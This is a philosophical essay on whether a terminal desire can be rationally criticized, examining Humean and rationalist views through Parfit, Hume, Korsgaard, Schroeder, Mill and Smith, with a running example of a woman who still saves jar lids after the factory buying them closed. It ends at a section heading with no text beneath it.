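# Whether an arbitrary terminal desire can be rationally criticized

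## What it is to criticize a desire

A terminal desire is a desire for something for its own sake, not only as a means to something else. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such a desire can be irrational. Humeans, named after the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, hold that no terminal desire is irrational in itself, although one may deserve criticism for resting on a false belief. Rationalists hold that some terminal desires can be rationally criticized even when the person who has them is not mistaken about the facts. Their best-known example comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man with an ordinary concern for his own future, except that he never cares about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays.

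A more ordinary case raises a different worry. For years a woman saved jar lids because a factory paid for them. She knows the factory has closed, does not hope it will reopen, and has found no other use for the lids. Yet she still wants them, now for their own sake. Something seems to have gone wrong with her, but it is hard to say what.

### Wanting something for its own sake

Philosophers use "desire" broadly, for a mild wish to cross the road as much as for a craving. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie instead think of a desire as a kind of perception in which something appears good. Appearances can mislead, so on their theory a desire can go wrong in an obvious way, whereas it is hard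 to see how a mere disposition to act could be in error. It would be rash to rest a case against the Humeans on this theory, though, because rats want to get away from cats and it is doubtful that anything appears good to a rat.

An instrumental desire is a desire for something only as a means to something else the person wants. Parfit's example is a man who wants to join a library only to meet a librarian. If a friend introduces them, the man has no unfulfilled desire left, even though he never joined. The same test applies to the woman's desire for lids. While the factory was still buying them, a neighbour who gave her the money would have given her everything she wanted. Now the money would not satisfy her desire, because she wants the lids for their own sake.

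A desire can be both terminal and instrumental. A father may want his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. Other desires look instrumental but aren't quite. Someone woken at night by a drunk may want to hold her tongue because doing so would be an instance of the tolerance she values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "realizer desire." Many people who save odd things have a desire of this kind, because saving is their way of being thrifty. Their terminal desire is for thrift, which few would think strange. The woman in the example doesn't want the lids for the sake of thrift, and would want them even if storing them cost her money.

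### Two senses of "arbitrary"

It is natural to call the woman's desire arbitrary, but the word covers two quite different complaints.

One complaint is that the desire is accidental in origin, because she has it through a quirk of her history. If the factory had paid for bottle tops, she would now want bottle tops. A terminal desire with this kind of origin is an accidental value. The other complaint is that the desire's content is arbitrary, meaning it rests on a distinction that no difference between the things desired supports. Parfit's man, for example, treats pain on a Tuesday differently from pain on a Wednesday, even though both hurt equally.

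The woman's desire, as described, is arbitrary only in the first way, because she wants lids of any kind. Its content would also be arbitrary if she wanted only lids from jars opened before noon and couldn't explain why the time mattered. Caring about lids but not bottle tops may already be an unsupported distinction, but lids and bottle tops at least differ in themselves, whereas the time a jar was opened makes no difference to the lid itself.

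A desire can also have arbitrary content without having an accidental origin. Suppose the Tuesday man's parents deliberately trained him, for reasons of their own, to ignore Tuesday pain. His indifference would then be no accident, but its content would be just as arbitrary. And many desires with accidental origins seem fine. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a small child comes to want its mother's presence for its own sake because her presence has so often come just before a dry bottom and a full stomach. The woman's desire for jar lids has the same kind of history, though the child's desire has a better object. So a successful argument against the Tuesday man would not yet apply to the woman. An argument against her that relied only on the origin of her desire would also count against the child.

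### Reasons that favour and reasons that move

Criticizing a desire usually involves saying something about reasons, and "reason" is also ambiguous. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or an attitude. A motivating reason is a consideration for which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it, and it may also be her motivating reason. But if she is corrupt, her motivating reason may be that the tax will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which does not count in favour of the tax.

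Some facts explain what a person does without being a reason of either sort. The factory explains why the woman wants lids, but it is no longer her reason for saving them, and its former existence does not count in favour of saving another one today.

A normative reason need not be decisive. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, even if the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason to keep quiet. Normative reasons also do not depend on whether the agent knows about them. Parfit, in *Rationality and Reasons*, ties reasons to the facts and rationality to the agent's beliefs. In his example, a hotel guest who wrongly thinks the building is burning may be rational to leap from it into a canal, although nothing counts in favour of leaping. We can therefore make two distinct charges against a desire, that there is no reason to want the thing and that it is irrational to want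 it given what one believes. Parfit adds that the two questions have the same answers once a person knows the relevant facts. This is why the disputed cases almost always involve well-informed people. The woman knows about the factory and the Tuesday man knows how much the pain will hurt, so neither has ignorance as an excuse.

### Three claims under Hume's name

Philosophers attach the label "Humean" to at least three claims, and they often slide from one to another.

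1. Belief alone never moves anyone to act, and some desire is always needed. This is the Humean theory of motivation, a claim about psychology.
2. What an agent has normative reason to do depends on what that agent wants. This is the Humean theory of reasons, or subjectivism.
3. No terminal desire is irrational in itself.

The claims about reasons and about irrationality are usually held together, and philosophers call the pair the Humean view. The theory of motivation is separate, because a rationalist can accept that nobody acts without a desire and still think that some of the desires people act on are irrational.

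Mark Schroeder, in *The Humean Theory of Reasons*, calls a well-known argument from motivation to reasons the Classical Argument. The argument is that nothing can be a reason for someone unless it could move that person to act, and nothing moves a person to act without a desire, so nobody has a reason without a desire. Schroeder finds many of the published objections to it fairly conclusive, but he is a Humean about reasons on other grounds. In his example, Ronnie likes dancing and Bradley can't stand it, so the fact that there will be dancing at tonight's party is a reason for Ronnie to go and a reason for Bradley to stay away. Their reasons plainly differ because of a difference in their psychology. Schroeder suggests that if all reasons have a common explanation, we should look for it in cases like this one, where we can compare people whose reasons differ. He rightly presents this second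 argument as highly defeasible, since psychology may help to explain some reasons without helping to explain all of them, as Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) point out in *Practical Reason*.

Donald Hubin (1999), in *What's Special About Humeanism*, separates two theses about reasons. The first is that whoever has a reason for an end has a reason for the means to it. The second is that reasons ultimately come from what the agent happens to want or care about. Only the second is distinctively Humean. A rationalist can accept the first and still disagree with the Humean about which ends there is reason to pursue.

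It is uncertain how much of this Hume himself believed. Hubin finds nothing in Hume that could count as a theory of practical rationality, and Schroeder thinks there is an excellent case that Hume was not a Humean about reasons. According to *Morals, Motivation, and Convention* (1991), the theory of motivation is clearly present in Hume, but the theory of justifying reasons is much harder to attribute to him.

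The dispute is substantive. If Katie needs help, everyone seems to have a reason to help her, whatever they are like. This is hard to explain if every reason depends on the psychology of the person who has it. Schroeder traces several forms of scepticism about morality to this difficulty, including John Mackie's conclusion that all moral claims are false.

### What rational criticism is, and what it is not

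People criticize desires on many grounds other than irrationality. A desire may be bad for the person who has it. Parfit imagines choosing a painful death to save several strangers, knowing that the rest of his life would have been well worth living. The choice is worse for him, but he does not think the desire behind it is irrational. A desire may also be immoral. Parfit writes that having no concern at all for others is deplorable but may not be irrational. Or a desire may just be odd. Many people badly want not to hear squeaking chalk, though they don't mind other squeaks of nearly the same pitch and timbre, and Parfit sees nothing irrational in that either. A Humean can therefore accept that the lid-saver is eccentric, or that her hobby is ruining her, without accepting that her desire is irrational.

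Criticizing an act also differs from criticizing the desire behind it. Some people at the edge of a precipice feel an urge to jump, though they don't want to die. Acting on the urge may well be irrational, but Parfit notes that this does not show that the urge itself is irrational, since some of these people want to soar through the air, and soaring is worth wanting. Humeans need a similar distinction. In *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, Neil Sinhababu describes how seeing something or thinking of it vividly can give a desire more force at the moment of action than its standing strength warrants. A person in that state may act irrationally, by the Humean standard of satisfying desires, without having any irrational desires.

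The remaining kind of criticism appeals to reasons or to good reasoning, and it has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form appeals to procedural rationality, which is reasoning well by rules that favour no particular ends, such as consistency and attention to evidence. In *Structural Rationality in Desire*, Alex Gregory (2024) explores criticism of this sort, on which a desire is irrational because it fails to cohere with the person's other mental states. Wallace and Kiesewetter report that most Humeans accept some coherence requirements but see no room for rational criticism of individual ends. The stronger form appeals to substantive rationality, which is wanting and doing what there is in fact reason to want and do. Someone who calls a desire substantively irrational is criticizing what the person wants, however well it coheres with that person's other mental states.

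Parfit uses "irrational" more broadly than most people do. In ordinary use it is an extreme criticism, as "wicked" is among moral criticisms, but for brevity he applies it to anything open to rational criticism. The more open to such criticism a desire is, the weaker the reason for acting it provides. A wholly irrational desire directly provides no reason, though it may provide one indirectly. For example, a claustrophobic man who knows he is perfectly safe has a reason to leave a small room, because he intensely dislikes being in it. Some of Hume's followers refuse to call any desire irrational. Parfit thinks this refusal matters little if they agree that some desires give no good reason for acting, and he seems right about this.

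### Parfit's three versions of the Present-aim Theory

Parfit also gave a useful classification of the positions. He uses "the Present-aim Theory" for a family of views on which what people have most reason to do depends on what they want or value when they act, not on what would be best for them over their whole lives. He distinguishes three versions.

On the Instrumental version, a person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil their present desires. Only terminal desires count, because counting desires for the means as well would count the same end twice. Stronger desires weigh more, though several weaker ones together can outweigh the strongest. This version does not assess the ends themselves, so the woman's desire for lids counts according to its strength.

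The Deliberative version bases reasons on what a person would want after ideal deliberation, which means knowing the relevant facts, thinking clearly and being free from distorting influences. A fact is relevant if learning it would change what the person wants. Any desire that would remain after this deliberation provides a reason, whatever it is a desire for. The woman already knows that the factory has closed, so there is no obvious fact left to tell her, and whether her desire would survive more reflection is a question about her psychology.

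On the Critical version, some desires are intrinsically irrational and provide no good reason for acting, even in someone informed and clear-headed. Others may be rationally required, so that a person can be criticized for lacking them. A set of desires can also be irrational when no single member is, as when someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. This is the rationalist's position. It allows for criticism of the woman's desire for lids, but someone still has to show that the desire is irrational.

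Most of the dispute is over the border between the Deliberative and Critical versions. Parfit imagines a man who, knowing the facts and thinking clearly, would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched, and who owns a machine that could destroy it. On the Deliberative version, it would be rational for him to switch the machine on. Its defenders may answer that no such preference would survive ideal deliberation. If they mean that a person with that preference does not count as "thinking clearly", they have decided in advance which desires are irrational, and so have conceded the point. If they mean it as a prediction, it is hard to know whether it is true. Even if it is, Parfit thinks that a complete theory of rationality should condemn such desires whether or not any sensible person would have them. Wallace and Kiesewetter place the border in the same spot. On their view,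 theorists who "launder" desires by correcting false beliefs are still working within the Humean framework, but they leave it once they discard desires as objectionable in substance.

Parfit observes that the Instrumental and Deliberative versions each combine a claim about what people have most reason to do with the claim that desires cannot be intrinsically irrational. The Critical version is an intermediate position that gives up the claim about irrationality but keeps a qualified form of the claim about reasons. It holds that people should fulfil whichever of their informed desires are not irrational.

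In *Rationality and Reasons* Parfit went further and held that desires provide no reasons at all. If the lids give the woman pleasure, or if losing them would distress her, she has a reason to keep them, but that reason comes from the pleasure or distress and not from her desire. He thinks the deepest disagreement is over whether people have reasons for their desires and aims. In his view, a theory that derives all practical reasons from desires can neither allow for such reasons nor explain them.

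## Hume's argument that no terminal desire is contrary to reason

The best-known argument that people cannot have reasons for their basic aims comes from Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume set out to refute the old view that a good person is someone whose reason overcomes their passions. He used "passion" to mean desires and emotions of every kind, calm or violent. He held that reason and passion cannot really conflict, and he gave two arguments for this that are easy to confuse.

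### An argument from motivation and an argument from truth

One of Hume's arguments is that reason alone cannot move anyone to act. He thought reasoning either works out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or discovers causes and effects. A merchant uses arithmetic to add up his accounts, but he does so because he wants to pay a debt. People use causal reasoning to learn what will bring them pain or pleasure, but their impulse to avoid or pursue it comes from the prospect of the pain or pleasure. If they cared about neither the cause nor the effect, the connection between the two would not matter to them. Hume infers that reason cannot hold back a passion either, because only a contrary impulse could do that and reason cannot produce one. This is why he says that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions."

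The other argument is about truth, and it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Only something that represents the world can be contrary to reason, because being contrary to reason consists in a mismatch between a representation and the thing it represents.
2. A passion represents nothing.
3. Therefore no passion is contrary to reason.

Hume supports the claim that passions represent nothing by saying that when he is angry, he no more refers to another object than when he is thirsty, sick, or more than five feet tall.

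Only the argument from truth bears directly on whether a terminal desire can be irrational. Even if reason never moves anyone to act, we might still be able to use reason to judge what does, just as a referee can judge a match without playing in it.

### Hume's two exceptions

Hume allowed that people may call a passion unreasonable in two senses. It may rest on the false supposition that something exists, or a person acting on it may choose means that won't achieve the end, like a thirsty man who drinks seawater.

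Both cases involve a false belief, and Hume faults the belief rather than the desire: "'tis not the passion, properly speaking, which is unreasonable, but the judgment." The man is mistaken about seawater, but his thirst is not unreasonable. Michael Smith, in *Reason and Desire*, notes that examples of Hume's kind depend on failures of theoretical reason, which is reasoning about what is the case. So the exceptions don't weaken Hume's main claim.

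Hume holds that a desire is not contrary to reason unless it rests on a false belief, however extreme the desire is. Someone who would "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" is not opposing reason. Neither is someone who chooses total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease, or who prefers what they admit is their own lesser good to their greater, so even prudence is not a requirement of reason. The man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays does not oppose reason either, since he knows how much the pain will hurt.

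Hume also thought that passions give way as soon as people see their mistake. If he wants a fruit because he thinks it delicious, and someone convinces him that it isn't, he stops wanting it. But passions often persist. Parfit's claustrophobic man knows he is perfectly safe and still badly wants to leave the small room. If only judgments could be at fault, there would be nothing to criticize once the man judged correctly, yet that is when a phobia looks least reasonable. Hume can consistently reply that the man's fear is unpleasant and inconvenient but not contrary to reason. But then a man who is afraid because he wrongly thinks the ceiling is about to fall is open to a criticism that doesn't apply to an equally frightened man who knows the ceiling is safe.

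### Whether a passion represents anything

Taken literally, the premise that a passion represents nothing is false. People are angry at someone and about something, and whoever wants, wants something in particular. A few paragraphs later, Hume himself describes a resentment that makes him desire another man's "evil and punishment", which are the object of that desire.

Humeans can repair the premise by appealing to what philosophers call direction of fit. If the sky is clear, a belief that it is raining is mistaken, whereas a wish for rain is unfulfilled but not mistaken. So a desire does represent something, but not as already being the case. The argument requires only that desires be neither true nor false.

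Stampe and Oddie would object that a desire is an appearance of goodness, and that appearances can be wrong. But a wrong appearance need not be irrational. A straight stick in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight, and that doesn't make the person irrational. So the conclusion that desires are not irrational may be true even on their theory, and the premise about reason is the more doubtful one.

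### Whether reason is only about truth

Equating "contrary to reason" with "false" doesn't work well even for beliefs. A gambler who is certain that a horse will win because he dreamt it is still unreasonable if the horse wins. Parfit's hotel guest, who jumps into the canal falsely believing that the building is on fire, may be rational. A Humean could respond by asking instead whether the person had good grounds for the belief. But that tests how well a state of mind responds to reasons, and it is no longer obvious that only beliefs can fail such a test.

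Intentions seem able to be contrary to reason even though they are neither true nor false. For example, a man might intend to be in Oslo at noon and also intend to be in Lima at noon, knowing that he can't do both. He has no false belief, but he is surely being irrational.

Parfit replies to Hume that there is practical reasoning, about what to want and do, as well as theoretical reasoning, about what is true. Hume's premise describes only the theoretical kind. Even if a desire isn't false, a person may still have strong reason not to have it, and it would then be contrary to practical reason.

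Because of this reply, the argument from truth can't settle the dispute by itself. But Parfit still has to show that there are reasons for and against terminal desires, and a Humean may fairly ask what those reasons could be. The argument from motivation is relevant again here because it is half of the Classical Argument, which concludes that nobody has a reason without a desire.

### Korsgaard on reasons that fail to move people

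The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks this use of the argument from motivation fails. In *Skepticism about practical reason* (1986), she distinguishes content scepticism, the doubt that reason gives any substantive guidance about what to do or pursue, from motivational scepticism, the doubt that reason could move anyone even if it did. She argues that motivational scepticism always depends on content scepticism for its force.

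Korsgaard agrees that a practical reason must be able to move people, but only insofar as they are rational. Rage, grief or illness can prevent someone from being moved by a good reason, much as they can prevent someone from believing the conclusion of a good argument. So if a consideration fails to move someone, it may not be a reason for them, or they may be irrational. To rule out the second possibility, a sceptic must already have shown that reason does not require anyone to be moved by that consideration, which is content scepticism. Korsgaard makes the same objection to Bernard Williams, who extended Hume's argument by tying an agent's reasons to the motives that agent already has.

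Korsgaard adds that Humeans need the same allowance for irrationality. One can easily imagine a being that can work out which actions would achieve its ends but isn't moved to take them. Being moved by means-end reasoning therefore takes more than skill at causal reasoning. She calls it "true irrationality" when a person recognizes a reason and fails to respond to it, for instance by not taking an obvious and available means to an end. On her reading, Hume can't allow for this and has to conclude that the person didn't want the end after all, or wanted something else more.

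In *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, Paul Russell thinks Korsgaard has left out the hard part, which is explaining how pure practical reason could motivate us. He compares her to someone who believes in cold flames. We know roughly how hot flames set things alight, but if we ask how a cold flame could do it, it's no answer to be told that anything it fails to light isn't really flammable. Similarly, Humeans can point to desires as the source of motivation, whereas Korsgaard tells us only that people who aren't moved by pure practical reason aren't being rational.

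This is a fair complaint about her psychology, but it is not enough to defend Hume's conclusion. Reasons that cannot move anyone, if there are any, might still count against a desire. To reach Hume's conclusion, a sceptic would have to add that every genuine reason can move people, and that only their existing desires could supply the motivation. Russell notes that a sceptic could argue this way, but he does not claim to have shown that the Humean view is correct.

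### Whether Hume left any practical reason standing

The argument from truth also implies, awkwardly for Humeans, that failing to take the known means to one's own end need not be contrary to reason. Suppose a man has a toothache and wants above all to be rid of it. He knows that the dentist next door would cure it at once for free, but he stays in his chair. He has made no false judgment, so by Hume's test he is not acting contrary to reason. Yet most people who call themselves Humeans would say that he is irrational for staying there.

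In *Was Hume a Humean?*, Millgram (1995) observes that "Humean" has become a synonym for "instrumentalist", meaning someone who thinks that the only practical reasoning is means-end reasoning aimed at satisfying desires one already has. Millgram reads Hume as more radical, denying that there is any practical reasoning at all. In *Hume and practical reason*, Kong (2013) rejects this sceptical reading, which she also finds in Korsgaard and Jean Hampton, and warns that it would leave Hume unable to justify parts of his own political philosophy.

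The passage on the two exceptions fits the sceptical reading well. When Hume discusses people who choose insufficient means, he faults their beliefs about causes and effects. He does not add that reason requires people who know the right means to take them. If Millgram is right, terminal desires are not contrary to reason for the same reason that headaches aren't, and this gives them no authority over what anyone should do. A present-day Humean who wants to criticize the man with toothache needs a further principle that Hume's argument doesn't supply.

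### Whether Humeans are entitled to the means-end norm

The missing principle is that people ought to take the means to their ends. In *Against all reason?*, Finlay (2009) reports an objection to it from Thomas Nagel, Hampton and Korsgaard. The principle is supposed to bind people whatever they desire, so it cannot get its authority from any particular desire. Humeans who accept it therefore accept at least one norm that doesn't depend on what anyone wants, and it is hard to see on what grounds they reject others, such as a norm against ignoring pain because it falls on a particular day.

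Korsgaard developed the objection in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (2008), which first appeared in 1997. Hubin (2001) sets out her argument in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*. On his account, it begins with how Humeans identify a person's ends. If a person's end is whatever they want most, and what they do reveals what they want most, then nobody can fail to pursue their ends. A norm requiring people to pursue their ends then can't guide anyone, because nobody can violate it. Humeans can avoid this by separating what people really want from what they pursue. But then they must say that people ought to pursue what they really want, and Korsgaard thinks this goes beyond means-end rationality. She concludes that reason can't require people to take the means to their ends unless it also requires them to have certain ends. She later tried to derive such ends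 from what it is to be an agent.

In *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason* (2001), R. Jay Wallace discusses how people can be clever in pursuing ends they don't endorse, a fact that is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. A man who despises his own gambling may plan his trips to the casino well or badly. If he carelessly gets on the wrong train, he has made a mistake about means, though neither he nor anyone else thinks he ought to be going.

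Hubin agrees with Korsgaard that a norm nobody could violate would be empty, and compares it to the king's command in *The Little Prince* that the sun set at the hour when it was going to set anyway. But he argues that this is a problem only for those who define preferences by behaviour, which Humeans needn't do. In his example, Amelia wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother and pursues harmony as a way of getting it. Harmony won't work, and she would do better to stand up for herself. What she does, what she pursues and what she values for its own sake are all different, so a Humean can give her advice that she isn't already following.

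In a variation on the case, a healthy relationship is out of reach, but Amelia will keep wasting effort on it as long as she wants it for its own sake. Hubin says that she then has reason to get rid of this terminal desire, because without it she would achieve more of her other ends. A Humean could tell the lid-saver the same thing if her collection were crowding out everything else she cared about. This criticizes her for having the desire only in light of her other desires, so it would not apply if lids were all she wanted.

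Hubin answers the charge that Humeans rely on an extra, unstated norm by borrowing from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Courts decide whether a law is valid by tracing it to more basic rules, and ultimately to one that officials simply accept. Hart held that this last rule is neither valid nor invalid, because it sets the standard of validity, as the metre bar in Paris once set the standard for a metre. Hubin thinks an agent's ultimate ends play the same role. On his view, calling an action rationally advisable just means that it stands in the right relation to those ends, and it makes no sense to ask whether the ends are rationally advisable in themselves.

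This makes the Humean position consistent, but with a drawback that Hubin openly accepts. He would urge committed Nazis to act against their reasons, in his sense of "reasons", so calling an act rationally advisable does not recommend it. It only describes how the act looks from the agent's point of view. A rationalist can agree with all of that and still ask whether anything counts in favor of the agent's ends. Hubin allows other kinds of evaluation and denies only that they concern rational advisability, so much of the dispute with Parfit remains unresolved.

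James Dreier (1997) offers Humeans a different defence. He grants that the means-end norm binds people whatever they want, but argues that it is unlike other norms. His model is Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise. The Tortoise accepts P, and accepts that if P then Q, but won't accept Q. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if both claims are true then Q is true, but the Tortoise still won't accept Q. *Constructivism and particularism* explains why adding more premises will never help. If rules of inference license us only through our knowledge of them, we have premises but no way to use them.

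Dreier imagines someone with the same trouble in action. She wants an end and sees the means, but isn't moved to take it. Giving her a new desire, to take the means to her ends, wouldn't help, because she would also have to be moved to take the means to satisfying that desire. So no desire can replace the means-end norm, and without it a person could not have reasons for action. A person can have reasons without other norms. The Tuesday man, whatever he is missing, has plenty of reasons and acts on them sensibly. This gives Humeans a principled reason to accept the means-end norm but not the others.

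Skidmore (2002), in *Skepticism about Practical Reason*, classes Dreier's and Korsgaard's arguments as transcendental arguments, which defend a norm by showing that something we can't do without depends on it. The strength of such an argument depends on whether we really can't do without that thing. In *Practical Nihilism*, Millgram raises this objection to Korsgaard, who assumes that we can't give up practical norms altogether. Dreier is open to the same objection. Even if he is right that the means-end norm is special, it doesn't follow that it is the only genuine norm, since a norm might be genuine without being a condition of having any reasons at all.

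In *Against All Reason?*, Stephen Finlay rejects the instrumental norm, the general requirement to pursue the means to our ends. He argues that people would have to be able to violate such a norm, and that we would have to be able to reasonably expect them to follow it, but that no version meets both conditions. He suggests instead that each desire for an end brings its own requirement to pursue the means. On this view, Humeans have no general norm of reason to justify, but they still have to explain how a desire can require anything.

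### What present-day Humeans keep

Mark Schroeder and Neil Sinhababu, two contemporary Humeans, do not need Hume's claim that passions represent nothing. Sinhababu agrees with Hume that reasoning from beliefs alone never produces a new terminal desire. His main change is to distinguish a desire's standing strength from its force at the moment of action, which lets him explain the irrationality that Korsgaard said Humeans couldn't. A man with a toothache may on the whole want a cure much more than he wants to avoid the drill, but a vivid thought of the drill keeps him from going to the dentist. He is irrational by Humean standards, even though he has no false beliefs and neither desire is itself irrational.

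Schroeder keeps the claim that every reason depends on some desire, but drops the assumption that a stronger desire always gives a weightier reason. He also argues that everyone could share some reasons, because any desire would support them. The reason to help Katie might be one of these. His account of weight is controversial, but it would let a Humean tell the lid-saver, as Hume could not, that her reason to save another lid may weigh almost nothing, however badly she wants the lid.

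## Desires that outlive their usefulness, and whether they rest on false beliefs

Even if the lid-saver has hardly any reason to save another lid, her desire for lids may not be irrational. By Hume's test, it can be criticized only if it rests on a false belief. She knows that the factory has closed, and it isn't obvious that her desire rests on a mistake about anything else.

### Mill on money and virtue

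Her history is common. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill observed that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, because it is worth only what it will buy. Yet many people come to want money for itself. Their desire to have it is often stronger than their desire to spend it, and may keep growing while they lose interest in the things they could buy. Mill thought that the desires for power and fame develop in much the same way, although power and fame also give some immediate pleasure. He explained these changes by association. People who have long found that money gets them what they want come to take pleasure in the money itself.

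Mill needed this explanation for a larger argument. He held that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, and that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. People who want money or virtue for its own sake look like counterexamples. Mill replied that for them, what was once a means to happiness has become part of it, as music and health are. G. E. Moore, in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), argued that Mill contradicts himself by saying that people desire only pleasure and then admitting that they desire money for itself. Moore may well be right, but Mill's observation about misers doesn't depend on the larger argument.

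Mill did not think that desires with this history are defective. He wrote that life would be poor if we could not come to enjoy for their own sake things that were at first indifferent to us, and he thought these acquired pleasures more lasting than the primitive ones. He ranked acquired desires by their effects. He thought utilitarians should encourage the love of virtue as much as they can, because it makes a person a blessing to others. The love of money, power or fame often makes people harmful, so he thought utilitarians should tolerate it only until it does more harm than good. People come to love virtue and money by the same process, so Mill can't have faulted the miser's desire for how it arose. On his view, there is nothing wrong with the woman's desire for lids if they please her and hurt nobody.

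Mill comes closer to Hume's concern when he says that people who want money for itself are made happy by having it, or think they would be. If a miser wrongly expects money to make him happy, he has made the kind of mistake Hume allowed for. He hasn't made that mistake if he wants the money without expecting it to make him happy.

Mill also distinguished desire from habit. People keep doing many things they first did for a reason, sometimes without noticing and sometimes against their considered preference. A woman might rinse each lid and drop it in a drawer purely from habit. Unlike the lid-saver, she would not mind if someone emptied the drawer, so she would have no terminal desire to criticize.

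### Four ways of wanting a lid

Several different states of mind could lie behind the same behaviour, depending on what the woman believes and whether her desire depends on it.

- Her desire may still be instrumental, and rest on a false belief that she hasn't noticed. She says she wants the lids for themselves, but she has a vague assumption that somebody will buy them one day.
- Her desire may be left over from a belief, now given up, that the factory pays for lids. This is the original case.
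- Her desire may come with a belief that lids are worth having. She thinks a large collection is a fine thing, and that people who throw their lids away are missing something.
- Her desire may depend on no belief and never have done. Lids have attracted her since she was a child, and the factory was a happy coincidence.

We can tell these cases apart by asking what would happen to the desire if someone corrected the belief. If she assumes that a buyer will turn up, she should lose interest in lids once she is convinced that none will. If she thinks lids are worth having, learning that there are no buyers will make no difference, but she might lose interest if a friend persuaded her that they aren't worth having. If her desire is left over, she has already learned the truth about the factory and still wants the lids. If her desire never depended on a belief, there is no belief to correct.

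A leftover desire and a lifelong fondness for lids therefore look the same today and differ only in what would have happened earlier. If the woman had learned in her first week that the factory was about to close, she would never have formed a leftover desire, but a lifelong fondness would have continued.

This test gives good evidence but isn't infallible. A desire may take a few weeks to fade after the belief behind it has gone. News can also destroy a desire that didn't depend on any belief about the subject. If the woman learned that the factory had poisoned its workers, she might never want to see a lid again, although she had never thought about the factory's safety. She may also believe that lids are worth having only because she wants them, and then persuading her that they are worthless wouldn't weaken the desire.

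Hume's exception for desires that rest on false beliefs covers the woman who assumes that a buyer for the lids will turn up. It doesn't cover the woman whose desire is left over from when the factory really did pay, because she has never had a false belief about the lids. Even when a desire did begin with a mistake, that isn't enough to condemn it permanently. A man may take up chess because he foolishly believes it will make him rich, and still love the game forty years after he learned better. The exception also doesn't cover a desire that depends on no belief.

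The belief that lids are worth having is harder to deal with, because Hume's exception applies only if such a belief can be false. Some philosophers think that calling something worth having expresses an attitude rather than stating a fact. If they are right, the exception doesn't apply here. Others might extend Mackie's view of morality to all value and hold that every claim that something is worth having is false. The woman's desire would then rest on a false belief, but so would the desires of everyone else who thinks their ends worthwhile, and a desire for lids would be no more open to this criticism than a desire for music.

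The exception singles her out only if some claims of this kind are true and hers is false. Rationalists readily accept this. Humeans can too, but they need to explain what makes her belief false without appealing to reasons that hold whatever she wants. They might propose that lids are worth having, for her, if she would still want them when fully informed. But then we have to find out whether her desire would survive the information before we can tell whether her belief is false.

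### What happens when the belief goes

Michael Smith's theory implies that nobody could have an instrumental desire that failed to go away when it should have, though people may think of leftover desires in this way. In *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality* (2004), a symposium with Edward Harcourt, Smith treats instrumental rationality as a kind of coherence between a person's terminal desires and their beliefs about means. Cox (2020), in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, sets out the accompanying account of instrumental desires. Suppose Jane wants to exercise only because she wants to stay healthy and believes that exercise will keep her healthy. Smith holds that her desire to exercise is "nothing over and above" her desire for health and her belief about exercise, suitably related. The relation matters because someone can have both and fail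 to put them together, like the man with toothache who stays in his chair.

Smith argues that an instrumental desire includes the belief that the act serves a further end, because the desire ends when the belief does. If Jane wants to exercise for her health and becomes convinced that exercise does nothing for it, her desire to exercise disappears at once. This is what we would expect if the belief was part of the desire. It would be puzzling if the belief had only helped to cause a separate desire in the past, since effects often outlast their causes.

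Cox thinks this is too quick, because some effects last only as long as their causes do. A light stays on only while the switch is on, and an instrumental desire might depend on a belief in the same way. Cox also rejects a more popular argument for Smith's view. According to that argument, a fully rational person who wants the end and knows the means must want the means, so wanting the means consists in being fully rational, wanting the end and knowing the means. Someone who fully obeys the law must likewise have paid their taxes, but paying taxes is part of what obeying the law consists in, not the other way round.

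Cox nevertheless accepts Smith's view as the best explanation of what we observe, because it requires fewer separate mental states and because a separate desire to exercise would add nothing to what Jane is already disposed to do. Cox's main reason is that if beliefs merely caused instrumental desires, the connection would sometimes break and leave behind "stray instrumental desires", which nobody has observed.

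If Smith is right, the woman's instrumental desire for lids ended when she accepted that the factory had closed. She now has a different desire for the same things, which must have developed separately. This fits Mill's miser, whose desire to have money grows while his desires for what it buys fade. Smith's view also means that no single desire was reasonable while the factory paid and became unreasonable when it closed. The belief about the factory helped to cause her terminal desire but was never part of it, so the desire lost no support when she gave up the belief.

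Her case could be worse on the causal view, because the state that once led her to save lids for money might be the same state that leads her to save them now, with nothing left to support it. Cox holds that fully rational people stop wanting a mere means once they no longer believe it is a means. A desire that outlasts that belief would therefore be a failure of procedural rationality, like continuing to believe a rumour after learning that its only source made it up. I suspect many people who feel something has gone wrong with the woman have a fault like this in mind.

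The lid-saver and the miser both seem to have stray desires, so it is not clear that nobody has observed one. Cox could reply that they now want lids or money for its own sake, which would make their desires terminal. But it is hard to think of an observation that would distinguish a stray instrumental desire from a new terminal desire for the same thing. With either one, the woman would save lids regardless of what she learned about buyers. She could also easily escape the charge of wanting a means without an end by coming to want the lids for their own sake, and she would go on saving them exactly as before.

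### Brandt's test

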